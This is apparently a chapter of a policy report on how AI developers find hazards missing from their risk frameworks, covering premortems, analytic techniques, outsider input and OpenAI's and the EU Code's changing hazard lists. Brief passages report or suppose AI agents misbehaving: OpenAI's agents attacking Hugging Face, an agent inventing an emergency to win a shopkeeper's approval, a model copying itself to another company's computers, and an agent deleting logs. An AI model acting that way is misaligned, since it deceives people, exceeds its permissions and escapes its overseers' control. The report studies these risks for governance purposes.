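The board's own table is less clear-cut, because it lists a failure of imagination as at least part of the cause in nine of the eighteen cases. Both findings can be true if an analyst imagined the event but the people in charge didn't. Hindsight also makes foresight look more common than it was. After an attack, an investigator searching thousands of old reports will probably find one that mentioned something similar, and nobody counts the warnings about events that never happened.

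People ignore warnings when most of them are false alarms, which is likely when real hazards are rare. Suppose a team scans 2,000 reports, and 10 of them describe a hazard that matters. If the team flags 9 of those 10 and only 5 per cent of the rest, it will flag about 109 reports, of which about 100 are false alarms. A manager who has read thirty false alarms may well skip the next report.

The Defense Science Board therefore recommended a standing office to narrow the possibilities to a few worrying ones, study those in depth, compare them with existing defences and give leaders options. A developer needs something similar on a smaller scale, because a wider search will mostly produce more unread reports if nobody has the job of deciding what to do about each flagged hazard.

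### What goes into each technique and what comes out

Intelligence agencies use *structured analytic techniques*, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible so that others can challenge it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) presents twelve. The table below lists some of the best-known techniques, along with methods from long-range planning.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Error it is meant to correct |
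|---|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | A threat model, or a decision to leave a hazard out | A list of what would have to be true, with doubtful items marked | Treating a belief as a fact |
| Premortem | A plan, and the announcement that it has failed | Possible reasons for the failure | Overconfidence, and reluctance to criticise colleagues |
| What-if analysis | One unlikely event that the team assumes has happened | An account of how it came about | Dismissing an event because it seems improbable |
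| Red cell | A rival's aims, resources and habits | Plans the rival might follow | Assuming that rivals think as we do |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Several explanations and all the evidence | The explanation with the least evidence against it | Looking only for evidence that supports a favourite explanation |
| Horizon scanning | Research papers, patents, product launches and other public sources | A short list of early signs | Missing developments outside one's own field |
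| Scenario planning | Current trends and the largest uncertainties | Descriptions of several different futures | Preparing for only one future |
| Backcasting | A description of one future | The steps that would have to come first | Treating a distant outcome as unrelated to present decisions |
| Indicator list | A scenario | Observable signs that it has begun, each with a threshold | Noticing gradual change too late |

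What-if analyses and premortems both start by assuming that something has already happened. The team doing a what-if analysis chooses a specific event, such as a model copying itself to another company's computers. In a premortem, the team assumes only that the plan failed, and each participant has to suggest what caused the failure. This makes a premortem better suited to finding hazards that are missing from a list.

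The members of a red cell play a rival, such as a criminal group, and plan as it would. Unlike the red-teamers in earlier sections, they don't need a model to test. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that the exercise fails if participants know too little about the rival and plan as they themselves would. For example, a team of engineers might devise a sophisticated technical attack when real criminals would phone an employee and ask for a password.

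*Analysis of competing hypotheses* helps a team interpret unexpected behavior. Suppose the update agent from earlier sections, which installs software for 40,000 businesses, has begun deleting log files at 300 of them. The team lists three explanations: the agent is freeing disk space, it is removing evidence of failed installations, or an attacker is giving it instructions. The team then looks for evidence against each one. If the disks are half empty, the agent probably isn't deleting files to save space. If it deletes the logs of successful installations just as often, it probably isn't covering up failures, which leaves an attacker as the remaining explanation. Most deletions happen at night, but that fits all three explanations, so it doesn't help the team choose. The method can't identify the right explanation if nobody has listed it.

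In scenario planning, a team often combines two major uncertainties. For example, AI agents could become common or stay rare, and companies could supervise them closely or hardly at all, which gives the team four futures to describe. The team can then look in each future for harms that are missing from its current list. The EU Code's risk scenarios are narrower, because each describes how a hazard the developer has already identified could lead to harm.

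With backcasting, the team might start from a future in which every hospital needs the same AI agent to operate. It would work back to the staff cuts, long contracts and bankruptcies among competitors that would have to come first, then check whether any of these are already happening.

### A premortem on the list of hazards

A premortem lets people say things they would normally keep to themselves. Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) gives the example of a military project whose software was too slow for the laptops soldiers would use in the field. Nobody said so until a previously silent team member raised it in a premortem. The developers had been reluctant to mention a shortcut that solved the problem.

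Suppose the update agent's developer invites eight people, including engineers, a lawyer, a support worker and an insurer. The leader goes through the framework and its list of hazards, then says, "It is 2028 and the framework failed because of something not on the list." Everyone spends ten minutes writing down reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason each until they have no more. Without the words "not on the list", most people would name malicious updates, which the list already includes.

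Here are four of the answers and what the team does with them:

| Answer | Decision | Scenario | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who write free software gave up because our agents buried them in error reports | New candidate | A report of a serious flaw goes unread, and criminals find the flaw | Reports that agents send to each project per day |
| Insurers required customers to use the agent, so nobody could switch it off | New candidate | The developer finds a dangerous fault, but customers would lose their cover if they stopped using the agent | Number of insurance policies that require the agent |
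| We cut the tests short because a competitor released first | A weakness in the framework, for its managers to fix | Testers skip the version that hospitals use | Tests that the company shortens or postpones |
| Criminals published a malicious update | Already listed under another name, so merge the two entries | Existing scenario | Existing indicator |

The insurer's answer also affects other hazards. Any threat model that counts on the developer's ability to withdraw the agent needs another look.

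The team next works out whether each new scenario is realistic. Suppose that all 40,000 businesses use a free program maintained by two volunteers, who can each spare two hours an evening. If one agent in 200 reports an error on a given day, the volunteers receive 200 reports. At ten minutes each, these would take 33 hours to read. The volunteers have four hours between them, so they read 24 and leave 176 unread.

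An indicator needs a threshold and a response. For example, the developer could stop automatic reporting to any project that receives more than twenty reports in a day, since volunteers could still read twenty in one evening. The developer should also ask the volunteers how quickly they are replying, because other companies' agents may be writing to them too.

Both new candidates may fall below the severity the framework requires for tracking. But monitoring an indicator takes far fewer resources than tracking a category, so the developer can keep watching a hazard that doesn't yet justify full tracking and reconsider it if the indicator rises.

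### Evidence for premortems

Advocates of premortems often cite a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on *prospective hindsight*, or imagining that a future event has already happened. *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the research, explains that people gave about 30 per cent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. Klein described this as a 30 per cent improvement in people's ability to identify reasons *correctly*, but the experimenters didn't assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones could all have been poor.

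A later trial by Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did assess quality. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan for fitting a torpedo with a fuse that would set it off near a ship without hitting it. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to identify risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Academics judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project on which the exercise was based.

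Of these trials, this one comes closest to testing whether a team can find a hazard missing from its list. However, the judges could recognise the missed risks only because those risks had already emerged in the real project. The trial also used a single case and at most twenty-five teams.

Premortems also make people less sure of their plans. *The premortem* describes a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, in which 178 students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. But once the students had suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. A developer's team might likewise regain confidence after proposing safeguards that nobody has tested.

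There is less evidence that people act on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams designing computer games. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons its project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found no difference in how people acted either. Across three studies and a pilot, 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who did a premortem became less overconfident, but they were more likely to blame an imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. At an AI company, this could produce a list of causes that includes criminals and careless customers but omits the company's release schedule.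 The leader can counteract this by asking everyone for at least one cause that the company could control.

EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reports a more favourable experience from Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility. A review of 39 premortems over almost eight years concluded that the technique had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. The premortems were for real projects, but the review had no control group and the reviewers were assessing their own practice.

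### Tests of the intelligence techniques

Intelligence agencies widely adopted structured techniques after mistakenly judging that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Artner, Girven and Bruce report in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* that the agencies did little to find out whether the techniques worked. They found only a few controlled tests, which were old and had mixed results.

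In a study published in 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004 the Mitre Corporation tested analysis of competing hypotheses and found that it reduced confirmation bias among people with no professional background in intelligence, but not among the specialists it was designed for. Participants worked alone, so the experiment didn't test whether the technique helps groups.

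The method is also laborious. With five explanations and twenty pieces of evidence, a team has to make a hundred judgements. Critics object that many of these judgements rest on unstated assumptions. A developer could reasonably reserve the method for a few puzzling incidents.

Appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view, has sometimes backfired. Artner and colleagues cite studies in which the practice made people more confident in the explanation they already preferred, perhaps because they felt they had dealt with the objections. Langan Riekhof and Lin nevertheless recommend a permanent devil's advocate for policymakers, to make them prepare for events that seem unlikely.

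Artner and colleagues also reviewed a small sample of intelligence reports. Those that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than the others. This is encouraging for risk identification, where breadth is the aim. But the researchers didn't assign the techniques at random, so the analysts who used them may already have been more thorough.

### What AI cases show

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that research papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. Policymakers didn't talk to researchers often enough to understand that progress.

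They had also assumed that a country without the most advanced chips couldn't produce a competitive model. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the shortage by tailoring their software closely to the chips they had, a technique computer scientists had known about for decades. A key assumptions check could have exposed the weak point by prompting them to ask what else might substitute for better chips. Developers face the same question when they assume in a threat model that only a few rich companies can build a dangerous model.

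OpenAI had already imagined models acting autonomously when it drew up its 2023 list, so its scenarios covered the general hazard behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though not the specific route. The attack seems closer to what the Defense Science Board calls a *known surprise*, one that an organisation should have seen coming but didn't adequately prepare for.

Meta's framework doesn't specify whether its workshops on new threat scenarios include premortems or the other techniques in the table. AI models could reduce the time and effort such workshops take. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest using them to generate more scenarios and to rerun war games in minutes. But more scenarios won't necessarily be more varied, as Lu and colleagues found when they repeated their automated search with the same model.

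### Can anyone tell whether a scenario was useful?

Critics object that scenarios mainly reflect what their writers already assume, and that nobody can score them for accuracy. If a scenario doesn't come true, its writer can say it was never a prediction, and a team that writes twenty scenarios will probably have one that resembles something that happens.

Developing scenarios can make people's predictions less accurate, as it did in two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that Artner and colleagues cite. Vivid detail may be one reason. If a story's three steps have probabilities of 50, 40 and 30 per cent, the whole story has a probability of only 6 per cent, but a reader who finds every step plausible may think it much more likely. A developer therefore shouldn't use a persuasive scenario as evidence that a hazard is probable.

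Defenders reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers several situations they might face, not to predict the future. The US military had a similar aim when it asked the National Research Council for help imagining alternative futures and giving decision-makers more time to respond. The request led to *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the first of two reports. In the second, the Council describes the purpose of forecasting as minimising surprise and preparing decision-makers.

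Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that people who have worked through a scenario know their resources and constraints, so they can change plans faster when something unexpected happens. A developer could get this benefit from a *tabletop exercise*, in which staff talk through a crisis as if it were happening. They might discover that nobody on the night shift is authorized to switch off the update agent.

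This defence is reasonable, but developers can check the claim it rests on. If scenarios help people recognise hazards earlier, the indicators should reach their thresholds before customers complain or journalists report the problem. Developers can record both dates, along with every false alarm. After a few years they would know whether the exercise had given them earlier warning.

Assumptions that all the scenario writers share are harder to find. One way is to list what the scenarios have in common. If a few large companies own the best models in all four scenarios, nobody has considered what happens when anyone can run such a model at home. The team should write a fifth scenario in which this is possible.

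## Input from outside the company

If the same staff write a fifth scenario, it may rest on the same assumptions as the first four. People outside the company are more likely to hold different assumptions, and they often know things that nobody inside does. A bank supervisor knows how quickly a rumour can cause a bank run, and a ward nurse knows what happens when test results arrive late.

Outsiders also have less reason than the developer to want a short list of hazards. Every hazard a developer tracks costs it money, and a bad test result can delay a release. A bank supervisor, for example, faces neither problem. But outsiders have their own interests. A small AI company may want a short list because it can't afford the tests, and a campaign group may want its subject on the list regardless of the evidence.

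### Who can propose a hazard

An outsider's influence depends on whether they can propose a hazard uninvited and whether the developer has to respond. OpenAI's published rules don't guarantee most outsiders either of these. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will use feedback "where appropriate" from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI adds the European Commission and other government agencies, and says it "may solicit" input from outside experts and "other stakeholders", who presumably include civil society groups and the people a hazard would affect.

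| Channel | Can it propose a hazard? | Does the developer have to respond? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office and Scientific Panel | Yes | Signatories of the EU Code must consider relevant information, and the AI Office can ask to see their key decisions |
| Other government institutes | Yes, by sharing findings | OpenAI makes no promise to reply |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, through its reports and taxonomies | OpenAI makes no promise to reply |
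| Academics and independent experts | Yes, by publishing or when a developer consults them | OpenAI makes no promise to reply |
| Civil society groups | Mainly through public consultations on laws and codes | OpenAI makes no promise to reply |
| Users and affected people | They can report an incident through a support ticket or form | OpenAI assesses possible incidents but doesn't promise an answer about its list |
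| Employees | They can raise concerns about how the company follows its framework | OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches |

The last two channels suit problems that have already occurred. An employee who thinks the framework omits a hazard isn't reporting a breach of it, although OpenAI might accept the complaint as a concern about "implementation". OpenAI's list of people who may propose updates to the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the head of Preparedness, the general counsel and executive leaders, but not ordinary staff.

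The Frontier Model Forum is outside each company but part of the industry, so it may share the industry's blind spots. Companies also influence one another directly. In a footnote to its 2025 framework, OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the five criteria OpenAI uses to choose tracked categories. OpenAI thanks other outside contributors only in general terms, so readers can't tell which of their suggestions it accepted.

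### A contest for less obvious hazards

OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes the Preparedness Challenge, a 2023 contest open to anyone, which sought unusual but plausible ways to misuse the company's models catastrophically. The contest was part of a programme on "unknown unknowns". Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, described these in a statement to the US Senate as risks "we might not yet realize we should be tracking".

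OpenAI received hundreds of contest entries in half a dozen languages. It graded them on technical rigour, uniqueness, clarity and the scale of possible damage, and gave each of the ten winners $25,000 in credits for using its models. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis in a strategically important country, interfering with patients' doses of medicine, and crashing planes by disrupting flight paths over the radio. OpenAI reported that the contest had revealed new types of risk.

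The financial crisis is similar to the bank run described earlier. But the contest was about misuse, so entrants had a reason to invent an attacker and overlook customers whose agents were only protecting their savings. The best entries also included a proof of concept, which favours people who can build one over people who know how a bank or a hospital fails.

OpenAI published the winners' topics and its grading criteria, but not what it decided to do about each idea. One winning idea concerned ransomware attacks, which fell under a category OpenAI already tracked. None of the winning ideas became a new tracked category in the 2025 framework.

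### How manipulation left the lists and came back

About 70 per cent of the entrants stressed the danger that OpenAI's models could make malicious people more persuasive. They described online radicalisation, polarisation and political influence. OpenAI was already taking this danger seriously, and in December 2023 it made persuasion one of the four tracked categories in its first framework.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached "medium" risk on persuasion by April 2025. A higher rating could have blocked a release, because OpenAI's rules at the time barred the release of models above medium risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025).

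That month OpenAI removed the persuasion category. It said persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and referred readers to its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions across society, such as technical standards that show where a picture or video came from. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework was meant for catastrophic risks and was only part of the company's safety work.

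OpenAI didn't specify which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Its reference to severe harm suggests the criterion was severity, but persuasion might also have failed because nobody could measure the danger well enough, or because the harm builds up slowly.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "one has to wonder" whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned of a troubling trend if companies play down risks just as their models approach them. The "medium" scores fit Bogen's description, but neither critic offered evidence of how OpenAI made the decision. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought it reasonable to deal with persuasion through terms of service because persuasion is hard to test for before release.

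In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objects that OpenAI left persuasion off even its second list, the Research Categories. Persuasion would have belonged there if the only problem had been measurement. Its absence suggests that OpenAI considered severe harm from persuasion unlikely or thought its other policies were enough, but the company confirmed neither.

Three months later the EU Code made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability level for models that people could misuse to substantially change others' beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, present the addition as a product of the company's own research on how AI manipulates people and don't mention the Code, which Google had signed. The Code may have influenced the decision,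 but the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

Google DeepMind's tests for persuasion include studies with human participants, a company representative told Axios (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*). Such studies weaken the argument that developers can't test persuasion before release, though they are less informative about influence that builds up over months of conversation.

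In May 2026 OpenAI listed harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI attributes the list of categories to its own risk assessment, but the Code is the most likely reason that manipulation came back. The four categories are the same as the Code's four specified risks, and the document's stated purpose is to explain how OpenAI meets its legal obligations.

Because of the Code, OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of hazards, but in a weaker form. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It sets capability thresholds and estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks. For manipulation, it still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

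### The dispute over the EU Code's drafts

Hundreds of outsiders commented on the Code's list of hazards while it was being drafted. Independent chairs wrote the drafts, with organisational support and legal advice from the AI Office. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They also held workshops for AI companies.

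The first draft, in late 2024, named six systemic risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, large-scale discrimination, and the use of AI to automate research. The list then changed as follows:

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, illegal discrimination, loss of human oversight | Signatories must consider accidents and infrastructure failures, violations of privacy and other rights, and large-scale harm to such things as democracy or economic stability |
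| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | A separate, optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Signatories must look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society |

In *EU AI Act* (2024), Hugging Face argued that the first list copied the priorities of a few large developers. It suggested that the drafters chose hazards that the companies already accepted because they needed the companies' agreement. In its view, the list almost left out the most likely danger, accidental harm from immature AI systems in wide use. One example was a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code. Hugging Face wanted people outside the companies, such as the Scientific Panel, to direct research into these risks.

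Hugging Face was guessing at the drafters' motives, but the drafters' own account partly supports the guess. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the considerations behind the list, including whether major international guidance already recognised the risk and whether developers, scientists or others had shown that they could assess at least part of it. Both considerations favour well-known hazards. If a bank supervisor had proposed the bank run, it would probably have done badly on both, because few people would have studied it.

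In the second draft, signatories would "commit to treating" five risks as systemic but only "commit to considering" the others. *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*, from the law journal MediaLaws, questions what this difference would mean in practice and whether companies should be the ones to judge threats to fundamental rights. Companies would have wide discretion even over the five compulsory risks. For example, they would have to decide what counts as large-scale election interference, which was disputed in Romania after the country annulled an election over an alleged pro-Russian campaign on TikTok.

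The third draft dropped discrimination from the compulsory list. Goldman and Kahn report that some Members of the European Parliament also complained that testing for disinformation and threats to democracy had become voluntary. The complaint was only partly true, because testing for harmful manipulation remained compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, urged the drafters to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

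Hugging Face wanted an even shorter compulsory list. In *EU AI Act* (2025), it accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk but suggested making the other three optional, at least until the next review. It argued that small developers can't prove they have dealt properly with a risk when scientists don't agree on how to assess it. It also objected that companies could define "harmful" and "manipulation" to suit themselves, and described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

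Outsiders, like developers, can be wrong about which hazards to leave out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack doesn't rebut Hugging Face's argument about costs for small developers, but it makes the company's comparison with science fiction hard to defend.

The final text kept all four compulsory risks and did not restore discrimination to the list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that harm to democratic processes appears among the examples developers must draw on when they look for other risks. A developer must therefore consider it but can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

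In the second draft, the chairs briefly explained the main changes, which helped participants see how some of their comments had affected the text. But the chairs warned that they might not yet have dealt with some unchanged passages, so someone whose proposal was missing couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it.

### Do different groups rank hazards differently?

The contest and the consultations show that people disagree about which hazards matter, but not how common each view is. People who enter a contest on misuse are not a random sample of the public, and their concern about persuasion may partly reflect OpenAI's own announcement, which put "individualized persuasion" first in its list of catastrophic risks. The number of submissions on the Code counts only the people or organisations that replied, so it doesn't measure opinion in the rest of Europe.

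The 2025 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues is more systematic, because all its experts rated the same list of risks. But a panel of experts can't show whether nurses, parents or small businesses would rank those risks differently. Company frameworks also can't be compared directly with these ratings, because companies don't choose hazards by seriousness alone.

Survey results can also differ because the questions differ. Suppose that experts and the public agree that AI-assisted fraud has a 90 per cent chance of costing $1 billion next year, and that an AI-assisted attack on the electricity grid has a 1 per cent chance of costing $1 trillion. The public would choose fraud if one survey asked them which is more likely, and experts would choose the grid attack if another asked them which has the higher expected cost ($10 billion against $0.9 billion). The two groups would seem to disagree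 even though they hold the same beliefs.

A developer that wants to compare groups' views fairly should give every group the same descriptions of hazards and ask separately about probability, severity and who would suffer. It should recruit members of the public at random and report how many declined. Before showing anyone the list of hazards, it should also ask, "What worries you that a company might not have considered?", because ratings help it choose among the listed hazards but can't add new ones.

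Average ratings can hide a danger to a small group. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI's decision on persuasion ignored context, because persuasion may be especially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI, and those living under authoritarian governments. If one respondent in fifty belongs to one of these groups and rates a hazard 10 out of 10 while everyone else rates it 2, the average is 2.16. The developer should look at each group's answers before combining them.

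### Objections to giving outsiders more influence

Well-organised groups might dominate an open channel. A trade association can pay someone to answer every consultation, while hospital patients usually can't. If a developer counts submissions, a campaign that sends 200 copies of one letter will outweigh a single engineer with a better argument. The developer can reduce this problem by merging identical proposals, asking who paid for each one, and seeking out people who haven't replied. The developer is itself an organised interest, so closing the channel wouldn't remove the influence of such interests.

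Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Outsiders can't see most test results, and a developer can't publish details that would help an attacker. OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons risks without access to classified information. But a person doesn't need secret information to propose a hazard, and a developer can often explain a refusal in general terms. When it can't, it could give the full reason to a body allowed to see it, such as the AI Office.

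Disclosure duties can also discourage a company from investigating. The Code's drafters dropped a requirement that companies' reports to AI regulators match their internal ones. One concern was that legal departments might demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. This is a good reason to let employees explore ideas privately, but a weaker reason to withhold the final decision on a hazard that someone outside the company proposed.

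A duty to respond to proposed hazards doesn't require a developer to track them, so the public list can stay short even if the record of proposals grows without limit. A company that trains frontier models can also afford to have staff read the proposals. If a developer received 354 submissions, as the Code's first draft did, and each proposed three hazards, one person would need about nine weeks to read all 1,062 proposals at twenty minutes each. If 70 per cent repeated an idea already on file and staff could recognise these quickly, the remaining 319 would take less than three weeks.

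### What a usable channel needs

People need a way to report a hazard without an invitation. They could use a short form to describe the source of harm, how the harm would happen and who would suffer. The form shouldn't require a working demonstration or knowledge of AI, and employees should be able to use it anonymously.

Second, the developer should have a duty to respond to proposals. It could name the person responsible and promise a decision within, say, sixty days. That person would add the hazard to the list of candidates, merge it with an existing entry, monitor it with an indicator or reject it. If the proposal affects an existing threat model, the owner of that model should also see the proposal.

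Third, the developer should publish its reason for refusing. For the bank run, it might write, "We will not track this hazard now, because our agents control less than 0.2 per cent of the deposits at any bank. We will reconsider if that share reaches 5 per cent." The bank supervisor could then check the 0.2 per cent figure, argue that 5 per cent is too high, or point out that other companies' agents might react to the same news.

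OpenAI published a reason for dropping persuasion but did not name the criterion it had failed, which left critics little to test. If persuasion was dropped because of problems measuring it, Google DeepMind's studies with human participants would be grounds for reopening the decision. If it was dropped because the harm was not severe enough, critics would need evidence that manipulation could kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company could use the rewrite to specify what evidence would change its decision.

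## Judging what developers publish about their procedures

A reviewer outside the company usually has only the published framework to go on, and the search for hazards may take up no more than a paragraph of it. To find out whether that paragraph describes a real procedure, the reviewer can look for answers to five questions:

1. How does the developer search for hazards?
2. Who runs the search?
3. How often do they run it?
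4. What would make the developer add a category to its list?
5. What record does the search leave?

Suppose the developer of the update agent from earlier sections writes, "We continually assess emerging risks and update our approach as appropriate." Even someone who had read every company email couldn't show that the developer had broken this promise. An employee reading the news might count as assessing risks, and leaving the approach unchanged might count as updating it "as appropriate." But if the developer promises that its safety team will hold a premortem every March and September and send the results to the board, a missing September report would show a breach.

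### OpenAI's promise to look for unknown risks

One of the five main elements of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was a promise to "continually run a process" to identify, analyse and track categories of catastrophic risk that the company didn't yet know about. Madry repeated the promise in his statement to the US Senate.

OpenAI explained clearly who would look for new hazards and who would decide on changes to its framework. The Preparedness team would watch for "unknown unknowns" and argue for adding new categories to the framework. It would send a monthly report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. Any team that wanted to change the framework had to draft the new text and summarise the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group would assess the case, the leaders would decide, and the board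 could overrule them. In an emergency, the Preparedness team could ask for a faster decision.

OpenAI therefore explained clearly how a hazard would be added to the framework once somebody had found it, but wrote much less about how to find one. It said that it would continually assess whether the list needed a new category, follow relevant research and monitor misuse. The first of these commitments states the purpose of the search without explaining how to do it. Following research reveals hazards that other people have already described, and monitoring misuse reveals those that somebody is already exploiting.

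The beta also contains a template for a *scorecard*, a table of a model's risk levels. Besides the four tracked categories, it has a row for "Unknown Unknowns", rated "Low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings are illustrative, but even a real "Low" could mean only that the team had looked and found nothing, because nobody can measure a risk that nobody has identified. The template gives sample evidence for each of the four named categories and none for unknown unknowns. Both of OpenAI's worked examples of the decision process also concern categories already on the list.

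The Preparedness Challenge, OpenAI's 2023 contest for unusual misuse ideas, is public evidence that the company did at least some of this work. The monthly reports would be better evidence. If the team kept to the schedule, it wrote about fifteen of them before OpenAI replaced the beta. A regulator could ask to see them and count how many proposed a hazard not on the list.

### What happened to the promise

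Version 2, which OpenAI published in April 2025, drops the promise to search for unknown categories of risk, along with the dedicated workstream, the scorecard row and the monthly report. A change log at the end lists twelve changes, including giving less priority to safety drills, which the beta had recommended at least once a year. The log does not list the removal of the search for unknown risks.

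OpenAI calls the list "key changes", so it doesn't claim that the log is complete. It could also argue that it replaced the search instead of dropping it, because the first item in the log refers to a "holistic process" for deciding which capabilities to track. But OpenAI describes this process in only a few sentences. It says it evaluates whether advanced capabilities create a risk of severe harm, using its own research and "signals" and, where appropriate, outside feedback. It doesn't set out any steps, assign the work to a team, or explain how anyone would come to consider a capability that wasn't already under discussion.

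Stelling and colleagues found other cases of companies weakening or blurring their commitments when they revised a framework. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible change from a weaker standard unless the company publishes a log of changes with reasons. The log alone isn't enough, because the developer chooses what goes in it. Readers can check more reliably by copying out every sentence in the old version that says what the developer will do, then looking for each one in the new version. This takes a few hours for a document of about twenty-five pages and would have caught the missing promise.

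Version 2 is more precise than the beta about what qualifies a capability for tracking. The table below applies OpenAI's five criteria to a hazard from the earlier premortem: agents send so many error reports to the volunteers who maintain a free program that the volunteers give up.

| Criterion | What has to be true | Error reports that bury volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can trace a path from the capability to severe harm | Yes: a report of a serious flaw goes unread, and criminals exploit the flaw |
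| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: the developer can count reports, but not how close the volunteers are to giving up |
| Severe | The harm could be thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only if a great many important systems use the program |
| Net new | The same outcome wasn't possible at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Probably: programs sent automatic reports in 2021, but agents can investigate faults and write far more of them |
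| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right | Depends on whether the harm is the attack or the slow loss of volunteers |

Two careful people could apply these criteria to the same hazard and disagree about three of the five rows, so a reviewer needs to see the reasoning as well as the decision. OpenAI says it documents the reports that the Safety Advisory Group receives, along with the group's decisions and reasons. It doesn't say whether it keeps any record of hazards that staff reject before they reach the group.

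New hazards are especially likely to fail the second criterion, but OpenAI can put them among its Research Categories. These also include capabilities that could undermine other safeguards without causing severe harm directly. The agent that invented an emergency to get a shopkeeper's approval might belong in an existing Research Category, which covers models that deceive people or sabotage safeguards. OpenAI periodically reviews what it has learned about each Research Category and sends the results to the Safety Advisory Group.

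But the criteria only help a developer choose which hazards to track from a list it already has. A developer could apply all five perfectly to a list copied from a competitor. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant, and reviews the whole framework at least once a year. A reviewer can check that the annual review took place, but can't tell from version 2 of the framework alone whether it included a search for new hazards.

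### OpenAI's documents from 2026

When OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so a reviewer has to read both frameworks.

In it, OpenAI says that it "has implemented a variety of structured processes" to identify systemic risks and develop scenarios, but it doesn't describe any of them. The next part repeats the description of the holistic assessment from version 2 almost word for word. OpenAI also gives a longer list of sources, including literature reviews, market analyses and monitoring after release, but it lists them under risk analysis, the stage after identification.

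The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework because it includes California's threshold of $1 billion in damage. An incident that could cause $5 billion in damage would be large enough for the governance framework, though not for the Preparedness Framework. But the definition of systemic risk covers only "foreseeable" risks, so OpenAI could argue that it excludes a hazard nobody had thought of.

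OpenAI also makes firmer promises about changes to this governance framework. It will assess the framework at least every twelve months and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Removing an important promise without announcing it would break this rule, but the rule doesn't apply to the Preparedness Framework, where the earlier promise disappeared.

OpenAI's legal department oversees the updates and decides which ones are necessary. The reasons it may consider include new laws, new model capabilities, incidents elsewhere in the industry and better safeguards. OpenAI doesn't list the discovery of a new hazard, although some discoveries would presumably count as a change in capabilities.

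The published document summarizes the full framework that OpenAI has to maintain under the EU Code. The full version may describe the "structured processes" properly. The AI Office could find out by asking for the name of each process, the date OpenAI last ran it, and what it produced.

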